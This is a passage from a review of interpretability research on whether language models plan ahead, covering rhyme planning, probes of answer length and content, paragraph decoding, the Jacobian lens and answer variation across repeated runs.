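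In nearly every model, the second line then rhymed with the new sound about as often as the model's second lines normally rhyme. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward the sound of "rain", it favoured "sun and rain" as the ending.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line had set up the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the remaining words had set up a rhyme with "brick", the model should produce one more often than chance, even without seeing "brick". All 23 models did, and lines written under steering led to the new sound about as well. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, starting from models with 1 billion parameters.

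The first of these results is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so steering that word from "brick" toward "rain" is much like editing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also switch to the new sound.

The fill-in test is better evidence, but a model can pass it with just a few words that lead into the target word. For example, "Sun and" leads to "rain" whatever came before. Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four examples from Gemma 2 9B to two attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions. These heads mattered at only a few positions, usually toward the end of the line, which suggests a plan that spans the last few words.

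Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about planning in couplets by Qwen-3 models. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Their traces show little sign of a planned rhyme when the model starts the second line. Partway through that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" activate, and the model attends back to the end of the first line to retrieve its sound.

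The researchers then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those of a different rhyme. The two larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the test for forward planning. The earlier words of the second line also changed, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. When the researchers left the steering on and gave the model either its original second line or the altered one, without the last word, it was equally likely to produce the new rhyme.

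There were some exceptions in the larger models. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for one particular word, such as "night", became active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers activated features like this at the openings of children's stories, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". This effect depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

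### Readable at the line break, but rarely used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui ask where a model stores the rhyme while it writes. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes, then patching, which copies hidden states from one run to another.

Researchers had each model complete 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyme word at the newline, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, predicting the word at the newline worked far better than predicting it from the words the model wrote next. In Gemma-3, the advantage over predicting from the first of those words grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, this advantage was not clearly above zero.

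The patching experiment used pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the model relies on the newline for the rhyme, then copying the newline's hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run should make the second line rhyme with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched in the largest models when the researchers copied the hidden states at every layer:

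| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. In every other model the rate there was 7% or less, although the probes could also read the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models. Those models get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself when they use it.

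Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. Up to about layer 30 of 62, the last word controls the rhyme. After that, its influence drops sharply and the newline controls the rhyme instead. Five attention heads do most of this transfer. Patching only the path through them changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching the whole hidden state at the best single layer.

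These rates come from five pairs of lines, with 20 samples each, and at the best layer the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Steering experiments, which used many more lines, showed the same pattern. A more basic limit is that the prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the score counted only the final rhyme. So the experiment shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme but doesn't test whether the rhyme shapes the words leading up to it. The newline could encode only the required sound, with the rhyming word chosen later.

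Smaller models show no sign of using the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, first reported that Haiku's pattern recurred in two open models with 1 and 2 billion parameters, since steering worked at a single position there too. A correction in July 2026 noted that this position was the final token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, rather than the newline, where steering had no effect.

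The follow-up, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), has such a model write a whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin suppressed the natural rhyme at the newline and injected "around". The next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at its end was no more likely to change than without the intervention. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

This could still mean that Jacopin had injected the wrong features. The search had selected features by the words they make the model output, and such features might have nothing to do with plans. So Jacopin also patched Gemma's entire newline state, at every layer, between poems that differed in one rhyme word. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching, a difference well within chance. The newline states of the two poems did differ, so the model had recorded something about the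 rhyme word there, as the probes would suggest, but it didn't use that information for the rhyme.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement among these papers comes from intervening at different positions. One paper reports that implicit planning is universal from 1 billion parameters up, another that it is rare even at 14 billion, and a third that only one of 14 open models has a working plan at the line break.

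The open-model studies largely agree about the newline. Maar and colleagues found that interventions there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, and Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?*, which did not include Gemma 2, found one only in Gemma-3-27B. Both studies found that interventions at the last word before the newline work in most models, but they describe this result differently. Maar and colleagues count a steerable representation of the rhyme at that word as forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe a model that keeps using the word it has to rhyme with. The second description seems better, because that word is already on the page and a model would need it to improvise too.

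The two tests of backward planning also set different standards. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and tested whether the second still led to its rhyme more often than chance. Even a slight tendency would pass, so this test may overstate planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on and tested whether the altered words made the new rhyme even more likely. If the steering is already strong enough to decide the rhyme, the effect of those words may not show, so this test may miss some planning.

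The same difference explains the conflicting results on "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering a model toward a different answer shifted its choice of article in all 23 models, including small ones. Hanna and Ameisen found that small models never wrote "an" when they should, though these models did have noun features. A model can have a tendency to match the article to the coming noun that is too weak to produce the right article without steering.

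How researchers find features and count successes can affect the results as much as the model does. In one of Jacopin's tests on a Qwen3 model, replacing one injected feature with another changed the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. In the experiment with "around", a simple count of lines with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 with steering, but many of those lines merely contained the injected word. Among lines without that word, the count fell from 17 to zero.

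Size explains only part of the remaining difference between models. Planning an article improves steadily with size in Qwen-3, and the newline begins to matter in Gemma-3 somewhere between 12 and 27 billion parameters. But Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline, while Gemma 2 9B does. Gemma gives the line break its own token, whereas Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it. This may make the newline a more convenient place to store information in Gemma, although the smaller Gemma-3 models have the same token and don't use it.

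Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the only model for which there is detailed evidence that a particular word, already represented at the line break, shapes the words leading up to it. No outside group can repeat the experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model's parameters. Haiku is also two years old, and none of these studies covers a current frontier model. Such models may well plan more, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason besides size. In ordinary training, a model that fails to predict "an" still gets the correct "an" as input for the next prediction, so poor planning does little harm to its later predictions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan.

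### How far ahead

Rhyme is close to an ideal case for planning. Unlike most prose, a rhyming poem fixes where the target word goes and what it must sound like, and the model has only about eight tokens in a line to reach that word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui compare couplets with general text. They had three large models continue 1,200 passages from a broad collection of writing and trained probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better at any layer than a guess based on how common each token is. The probes did far better in couplets at about the same distance.

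So models do not always show the foresight they show in couplets. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether ordinary text contains any plans. The probes had to pick an exact token from a vocabulary of at least 128,000, with only about 105,000 training examples, going by the reported sizes. A model could represent the topic of the next sentence without this test detecting it.

Even in the best case, the model plans little of the line in advance. At the line break, Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit", so it may not have settled on the last word. The "rabbit" features favoured a comparison, but the model still had to work out the rest of the line as it wrote.

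Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that a model writing the essay on the history of a town chooses "an" because it is going to write "abandoned mill", or words a sentence so that it can end on "railway". The evidence supports the claim that some models, in some kinds of text, plan a target word up to about a line ahead. To compose a whole paragraph in advance, a model would need to choose many such targets, in order, along with the words between them, and none of these experiments found anything like that.

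## What can be read about a whole answer before it begins

A model might hold information about its answer as a whole, such as its length or conclusion, without having planned any particular sentence. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such information at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their experiment bears most directly, of all those published on planning, on the claim that a long answer exists before its first word is written.

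### Six properties of an answer

The researchers trained probes to predict six properties of an upcoming answer. They chose properties that the first token does not reveal. For example, they discarded any story that named its animal in the first two words.

| Property | Sets of prompts | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval | Number of tokens, up to 1,000 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH | Number of steps, up to 8 |
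| Animal in a story | TinyStories, ROCStories | One of four animals |
| Multiple-choice answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA | One of five options |
| Correctness | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge | Right or wrong |
| Factual stance | CREAK, FEVER | Whether the model's stance on a statement fits the facts |

The researchers used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2), each in a base version and a chat version. Each model always chose its most likely next token, so it had exactly one answer to each prompt. The probes were small neural networks with a single hidden layer. The researchers trained them on 60% of the examples, used another 20% to pick the best model layer and probe size, and scored the probes on the remaining 20%.

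The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the chat models, and more weakly but still positively in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both chat and base models. In the animal task, which has four equally common animals, random guessing is right a quarter of the time.

The probes also worked on prompts from a different source, though less accurately. For example, a probe trained on one set of maths problems could predict the number of steps for another set, and the same held for story openings and the other tasks. In a comparison of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on larger models within the same family, but this trend did not hold across families.

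Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their entire response as soon as they have read the prompt.

### What the probes may have learned

The probes could have reached these scores by recognising the kind of prompt the model had just read. One of the length prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and anyone who has used a chatbot can guess that the answer will run to several paragraphs. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one. One of the multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, and one of the options is "populated areas", so a reader can predict the model's choice without seeing its hidden states.

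Dong and colleagues describe only one baseline, random guessing. A text-only baseline, like the one Jung and colleagues used for story events, would show how much of the result comes from the prompt alone.

Even a text-only baseline needs careful interpretation. Each model always wrote its most likely token, so the prompt fully determined the answer, and a good enough reader of prompts could in principle predict all of it. The important question is whether the hidden states contain information about this model's answer that an ordinary reader would miss. One test would be whether a model's hidden states predict its own answers better than they predict another model's answers to the same prompts.

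Dong and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation on the grounds that the properties become readable only after several layers. Length and step counts are clearest in the middle of the model, and the animal and the multiple-choice answer towards the end. They take this as a sign that the model computes the properties, and that the probes are not just picking up simple statistical correlations. But the probes read the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, which in the earliest layers contains little besides the identity of the last token. Attention has to bring in everything else, so the topic and difficulty of the prompt would also take some layers to become readable. The pattern therefore fits both explanations. Transfer between sets of prompts does too, since hard maths problems have features in common wherever they come from.

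Dong and colleagues asked each model to estimate the length of its answer in tokens before giving it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better, while the probes did far better than either. The researchers infer that models encode more planning information than they can state. But the comparison is weak evidence that the prompt is not enough to predict length, because the probe learned from a large set of prompts paired with answer lengths, while the chat models received no examples. A person with no practice at counting tokens would also do badly, and would improve after seeing a few thousand answers. The researchers also compared each estimate with the length of an answer from an earlier run, in which the model had not had to make an estimate.

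Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the animal and for correctness at evenly spaced points in the answer. The probes' accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers interpret this as three phases, in which the model forms an overview, then writes more locally, and finally has written enough to make the outcome plain.

The dip may simply be due to how the training data were collected. To get more data, the researchers cut answers off some tokens before the revealing word and added the hidden states from those points. If most of these cuts fell shortly before the word, the probes were trained mainly on the beginning and the end, where they did well. The extra examples also make the main scores harder to interpret, because some come from positions where the model had already written part of its answer, and the test data apparently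 include them.

The dip also doesn't show that the model lost an overview it once had. A probe reads one position at a time, but the model can use attention to retrieve information from the end of the prompt. Information that is hard to find at the newest token may therefore still be available at an earlier one.

Dong and colleagues are cautious about whether the models use any of this information, and call the causal relationship a primary challenge for future work. Hanna and Ameisen's later experiment with the animals, the most direct attempt so far to find out, found little sign that the models use it.

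### From six properties to a draft

Even if all the doubts about the probes were unfounded, and a model did settle all six properties before its first word, this would still be far from a draft.

Most of the answers in the experiment were short. For the story task, chat models had to write a single sentence introducing a new animal. For the multiple-choice task, models had to explain their reasoning in "one short sentence" before choosing, and for the task about factual statements, they had to write one short sentence of discussion. In one example, the model writes "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot", so the animal comes about a dozen tokens into the answer, which is close to the distance between a line break and a rhyme. Only the length task used long, open-ended answers, and an answer's content can't be inferred from its length.

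The properties also narrow the answer down very little. If one answer had all six, and the probes predicted each of them perfectly, there would be 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 1,000 possible combinations, or 640,000. An essay with only twenty independent two-way choices has more than a million possible versions, and a thousand-word essay has far more than twenty such choices. So a model could fix all six properties before it starts and still have nearly all of the choices in the essay left to make.

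For the essay on the history of a town, this would be like knowing that it will have about a thousand words, six sections and an accurate account of the railway. Someone commissioning the essay could specify all of that in advance without drafting any of it.

### The next paragraph

Researchers have tried to read the later text itself since at least 2023, when Pal and colleagues used linear approximations in *Future Lens* to predict tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state. In *Parascopes* (2025), Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues tried to recover the content of a whole paragraph.

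They define planning more loosely than Hanna and Ameisen do. They say a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded from its hidden states before the model writes it. A record of the topic would be enough, whether or not the model uses it.

Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model. They had it write up to a million texts, about ten million paragraphs in total, and saved its hidden states at the breaks between paragraphs. They then tried two ways of turning these states into text. In one, they copied the states from every layer into a fresh run of the same model, whose prompt was otherwise blank, and let it write up to 128 tokens. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the numerical code that a separate system, SONAR, uses to represent text. SONAR then converted the predicted code into words.

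For comparison, the researchers also had the model write a paragraph with no context, with only the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and with all the preceding text. They measured how similar each result was to the real paragraph and used a language model to rate how well the details matched.

| Basis for the new paragraph | Similarity to the real one | At least a moderate match in details |
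|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, copied into a blank run | 0.43 | 15% |
| Hidden states, converted by SONAR | 0.55 | 3% |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 | 17% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 79% |

A blank start scored 0.20, so the hidden states clearly contain some information about the coming paragraph. They indicate its subject better than its details. SONAR's paragraphs were at least related in subject to the real one 76% of the time, compared with 51% for paragraphs the model wrote after seeing ten tokens of the real one.

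Pochinkov and colleagues describe this as a limited lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens. This means that the hidden states are about as useful as a glimpse of the next 5 to 10 tokens for guessing what the paragraph is about, not that those tokens can be read from them. If a paragraph in the town essay opens with "The fire of 1871", those few tokens reveal the subject, and any competent model can continue from there. A lookahead in this sense is compatible with Ma and Rui's finding that probes on ordinary text could not identify the exact token eight places ahead. The researchers also note that similarity scores give extra weight to the first few tokens of a text, so the score may be too high for a decoder that gets only the opening right.

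The last row of the table partly serves as a text-only baseline. Running the model again on the text so far, without using the saved hidden states, would get much closer to the real paragraph than either decoder did. At the paragraph break, the decoders recovered only part of what the text had already made predictable.

Even a better score for the blank run would not have shown that the paragraph existed before the run began writing it. Like any run, the blank run writes one token at a time, so it can start with only a topic and a few facts and compose the rest as it goes.

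The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the entire text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. A larger Llama model summarised each text in four or five points, and a linear map learned to predict SONAR's code for the summary. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, and matched the details at least minimally only 24% of the time. The prompts specified a title, topics and length, so a reader who saw only the prompt would get the subject right almost every time. The decoder therefore recovered less than the prompt stated outright. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a model of this size either does not plan at the scale of an outline or does not store the plan in a form that a linear map can read.

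They lean towards the first explanation because of an experiment in which Gemma 2 9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. The researchers copied the hidden states at each position near the break into a blank run, then compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the similarity averaged 0.12 for positions before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call the model "relatively myopic" because it seems to start on the next paragraph only when it reaches it.

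The method favours that result to some extent. A blank run that starts from the middle of a paragraph on blockchain will continue about blockchain, even if the copied states also contain something about Mayan architecture. So the low figure before the break shows that the next topic isn't yet directing the writing, but it doesn't rule out that some trace of it is already there. At the break, the states can direct what follows. When the researchers combined states from two texts, one about to turn to kidney disease and the other to monster trucks, the layers about 60 to 80% of the way through the model had the most influence on which topic a blank run took up.

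For the town essay, this suggests that a model would settle on the fire only when it reaches the paragraph about it. The evidence comes from models with 3 and 9 billion parameters, and larger models may plan further ahead.

### Alternatives that the model did not write

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids probes altogether. The researchers instead train a network to compress a block of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They do this for the states before the output and for the states at later positions, and then measure how much one code reveals about the other. The measure is mutual information,

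I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes a and b. If the two codes are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b), the logarithm is zero and so is the total. The more often particular codes occur together, the higher the total.

The compression loses detail, and the highest possible value depends on how many codes the researchers allow. They therefore divide each result by the largest one in the same experiment and use the results only for comparisons. The method can show that a model's early computation is more closely related to distant tokens in one task than in another, as it did for path-finding and grammar, but it can't show how many tokens the model planned.

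In a task with more than one correct continuation, the hidden states before the output also contained information about correct continuations that the model did not write. The amount of this information varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

This makes it harder to infer from a successful probe that the model has made a decision. If the hidden states carry traces of two valid routes through a network, a probe may find one even though the model later takes the other. Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features were a similar case on a small scale. These early states look more like a set of options than a finished text, although the traces of unused routes could also appear simply because the model has read a problem that implies all the routes.

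### Words held in readiness

All the models discussed so far in this section are small by current standards. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined much larger ones, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which converts a hidden state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

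A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a small change to each number in a hidden state would alter each number in the model's final layer, from which the model computes its probabilities. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer state at the same position or a later one. They averaged over positions and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's ordinary output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

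Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labels, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. It is also based on how hidden states affect the output. The averaging picks out directions that tend to lead to a given word in many contexts, and so represent the word itself.

In one couplet, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night," and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which the model wrote as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the direction for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". The planned word therefore influenced the word before it, as "rabbit" did in Haiku. Only the last two words changed in the example the paper describes, although *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, states that such a swap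 changes "the whole line".

The lens also shows the gist of a reply while the model is still reading the user's message. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that the pain is gone. In the middle of that sentence, before the user has asked for anything, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safely" and "safe". In the base version of the model, the lens showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" at the same place, for both doses. In nine prompts that mention a bereavement in passing, words of sympathy appeared earlier in the chat model than in the base model, although both wrote sympathetic replies.

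This is better evidence of early preparation than most probes provide, and it suggests that training a model as a chatbot shifts some of the preparation to when the model processes the prompt. A reaction or theme appears early, such as "dangerous", which could lead to a one-line warning or a page of medical advice.

A word can also appear in the lens without contributing to the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared whether they asked it to name the language or to continue the text. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, because it wrote using information about the language that was available in another form.

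### How much fits at one position

If a model kept a draft in the form of words it was ready to write, the lens should find a great many of them at once. To count them, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each hidden state by adding the lens's word directions one at a time until another helped no more than a random direction would. They typically needed about 25 directions in the layers where the lens gives sensible readings, which run from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the end. Together these directions accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the hidden states. Anthropic puts the capacity at "only a few dozen concepts at a time".

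The number of separate ideas is smaller, because related words tend to appear together. In another experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked at each comma which words ranked among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were in the top 25 at any comma, counting all the layers in that range, and one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list was in the top 25 after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The researchers think the model was representing the category rather than remembering the items. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals dropped out of the top 25 within a few words.

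The words the lens finds at one position could not make up a draft of a thousand-word essay. They could contain the themes of a paragraph, and perhaps a short, rough outline, such as the founding, the mill, the fire and the railway. But the model would also have to record the order of these topics, and the lens gives only an unordered list. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens would not reveal how concepts fit together even if the model represented this.

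The limit applies to each position separately, and a model can look back at all of them. A prompt of 200 tokens, with 25 words at each, could in theory hold 5,000 words. To use that room, the model would have to store different parts of the essay at different positions and then find each part when needed. The measurements show no sign of this. In the layers concerned, the same words tend to stay at the top of the list from one position to the next.

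A draft could also exist in a form that the lens can't read. The lens identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and more than nine-tenths of the variation in the hidden states lies outside the directions it finds. The researchers computed it from passages of 128 tokens, so they never measured effects on text several hundred tokens away. From what they could identify, though, the part that the lens misses is mostly grammar and bookkeeping, so it is unlikely to hold the contents of an essay.

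They also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. On ordinary documents, most of the next-token predictions changed little and the model still wrote fluently, whereas almost every sentence should have suffered if the model's text were a readout of words stored in this form. The model did much worse at summaries and sonnets, where Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. The stored words therefore seem to matter for what a text is about and for meeting a difficult constraint, while the model works out most of the wording as it writes.

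## How much of an answer is still open when writing starts

One way to test for a draft without access to hidden states is to give the model the same prompt again and compare the answers.

The keys and values stored during prefill are the same on every run. If a user asks twice for the essay on the history of a town, that stored state can't have settled anything on which the two essays differ. Suppose the third paragraph of one essay is about the fire and the third paragraph of the other is about a strike at the mill. Then the model had not settled the subject of its third paragraph before the first word. (Rounding in the hardware can make the state differ slightly between runs, but Shi and colleagues expect this to matter little next to the random draws.)

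Agreement between runs proves much less than disagreement, because the prompt alone makes much of an answer predictable. So the test can show that a choice was still open, but not that the model composed anything in advance.

### Replies on behalf of the draft

The essays may differ only in wording. A model could store an essay's content in some form other than a draft and phrase it differently each time. It would then still have decided what to say before writing. So the comparison has to include something that rephrasing doesn't change, such as the final answer, or barely changes, such as the length.

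The model might instead store several drafts and select one through the first few randomly sampled tokens. Answers should then diverge early and vary little afterward. A researcher can check this by keeping the first hundred tokens of an answer and having the model write the rest many times. If the results still reach different conclusions, the opening had not selected a draft. Assuming more drafts could explain this result, but each further two-way choice doubles the number the model would need. A model with a stored draft for every continuation it might write would be hard to distinguish from one that has no drafts and can continue any text.

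The variation also disappears if the software always takes the most likely token, but getting the same essay every time doesn't show that it existed beforehand. A program that factors 391 by trial division also gives the same result every time, and it still has to do the divisions. More importantly, the software picks tokens only after prefill, so the stored state is the same whether it then samples or takes the most likely token. Switching off the randomness therefore can't add a draft.

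One remaining possibility is that the state always contains a single draft, the answer the model would give if it always chose the most likely token, and that random sampling moves the model away from that draft. Some results on GPT-3.5, described below, count against this.

### The same prompt, 200 times

Researchers have measured answer length across repeated runs more thoroughly than any other property, because companies that serve models want to predict how long each request will take. Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer each of 300 prompts 200 times at the model's recommended sampling settings. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

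Two of the prompts produced the same eight-token answer every time, while answer length varied for the other 298. The average answer had about 908 tokens, and the standard deviation of the length for a single prompt (σ) averaged about 162.

This puts a limit on any prediction made before the first token, however good the predictor. It has to give one number for 200 different lengths. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the best guess is their mean μ, and the average error is then

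E|Y − μ| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.798σ

where Y is the length of one answer. (The constant is the average distance from zero on a standard bell curve.) For Qwen3-32B the least possible error is 0.798 × 162.3, or about 130 tokens, roughly a seventh of the average answer. The best of the ten predictors that Shi and colleagues trained on the state at the end of the prompt had an error of 168. So a better predictor could remove at most about 38 tokens of error, and the other 130 depend on draws that have not happened yet.

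The lengths don't follow a bell curve exactly. A standard test rejected that shape for nearly three quarters of the prompts, but the measured average error was 0.783σ, within 2% of the formula. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from two smaller models and described the lengths as heavy-tailed instead, meaning that a few answers run far longer than the rest. In the six prompts they display, the longest answer was two to four times the median. Sixteen samples give little information about a tail, and the disagreement hardly matters here, because the typical spread is similar. It was 11.5% to 18.2% of the median length across the settings Wang and colleagues tested, and about 11% of the mean in Shi and colleagues' data.

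Longer answers vary more. For each of six models, Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line,

σ = αμ + b

with these results (the last two columns follow from the others):

| Model | Mean length μ | α | b | Spread σ | Least average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 555 | 0.204 | −1.4 | 112 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 676 | 0.116 | 147.6 | 226 | 180 |
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 814 | 0.203 | 5.6 | 171 | 136 |
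| Qwen3-32B | 908 | 0.149 | 27.4 | 162 | 130 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1,443 | 0.107 | 31.3 | 185 | 148 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1,480 | 0.168 | 12.2 | 261 | 208 |

They explain the line with a simple model in which an answer consists of segments, such as sentences, list items or reasoning steps. If there are n segments on average, with mean length m and variance v, and M is the number in a particular run, then μ = mn and

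σ² = vn + m² Var(M)

The measured σ grows almost in proportion to μ. In this model, that happens when the number of segments varies by a constant percentage, α. If only segment lengths varied, σ would grow with the square root of μ, because long and short segments would partly cancel out. For Qwen3-32B, α is about 15%, so an answer that averages 20 segments would typically have between 17 and 23.

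This is some evidence that more than the wording differs, since an extra segment usually means extra content. But Shi and colleagues did not count segments. A run that adopted a wordier style from the start would also be longer in proportion, so the straight line is consistent with either explanation.

The prompt roughly determines how long the answer will be. If a model had the same small chance of stopping at every token, the standard deviation of answer length would be about as large as the mean, but for Qwen3-32B it was typically 15% of the mean. In one example, with a mean length of 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping rose from near zero to near one over about 350 tokens. The spread also depends on the request. Answers to open-ended questions varied in length more than their mean length would suggest, and answers to tightly specified requests, such as rewriting code with given variable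 names, varied less.

### Reading the length in advance

Dong and colleagues had already trained a probe to predict answer length from the end of the prompt, but they did not show how much of its success came from the prompt's wording. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing comparisons, using only linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven datasets.

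When the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to count down from a given number, which fixes the answer's length, the probe's average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for always guessing the median. On the five datasets of ordinary questions and problems, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the error from guessing the median. If the model's state had contained the finished answer, the probe should have come much closer to its countdown result.

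For one combination, Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school maths problems, Merzouk and colleagues also measured what the wording of the prompt gives away and how much the answers vary:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the median | 58.7 |
| The prompt's length and word counts | 50.5 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other answers to the same prompt | 34.8 |

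The prompt's surface features account for half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median. The other half may reflect information about the model's own answer, or just more information about the problem than word counts provide. The last row shows how far a new answer typically falls from the others, and no predictor that has only the prompt can do much better. Merzouk and colleagues put the limit between 30.0 and 34.8. Most of the probe's remaining error therefore comes from sampling. If the model always chose the most likely token, the spread would be zero, as explained above.

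These results cover only answers that ended on their own within 1,024 tokens. That rule excluded about a third of Llama's reasoning traces, the longest kind of answer.

A second probe estimated the remaining length at every token of the answer. Merzouk and colleagues compared it with a countdown that starts from the estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. If the model settled the length at the start, later hidden states would not improve the estimate. The second probe was more accurate than the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, within a token of it in two, and less accurate in five. On the maths problems with Llama, the countdown's error was 44.0 tokens and the second probe's was 36.6.

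Some of this gain may come from the length being easier for the probe to detect, without the model making any new decision about it. The second probe was trained on an example at every token, while the first had only one per answer. When Mistral had to count up to a number stated in the prompt, the second probe's error was 70, compared with 138 for the first, even though the prompt had already set the length.

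*OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate predictor of the remaining length, built on a small network that guesses upcoming tokens. On ShareGPT, its average error fell by only a sixth as the model wrote, from 80.6 tokens to 67.6, even though less and less text remained. If the opening words had selected one of several stored drafts, the remaining length should have become nearly certain soon afterwards. The small drop only suggests that the length was still open, because a predictor that couldn't read the selected draft would give the same result.

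Merzouk and colleagues also looked at the word "Wait", which models often use to take back what they have just written. It occurred 55 times in 1,287 maths answers by Qwen3-4B. At that token the estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, whereas it fell by 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. If a draft had contained the correction, the estimate should already have allowed for it. But the probe may have learned that long stretches of text follow "Wait", which Merzouk and colleagues say their comparison can't rule out. The estimates were also poor in these answers. In the paper's example, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

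Steering Llama along the probe's direction at layer 24 shortened its average answer from 227 tokens to 155 or lengthened it to 283, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. The effect was erratic at two earlier layers. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the steering range after seeing the results, did not try a random direction for comparison, and did not check whether the steered answers were still correct. As with OLMo's stories, the steering continued throughout the answer, so the result doesn't show that a length set at the start governs what follows. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their findings because nothing in them shows that the model uses the estimate when it isn't being steered.

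### Where answers diverge

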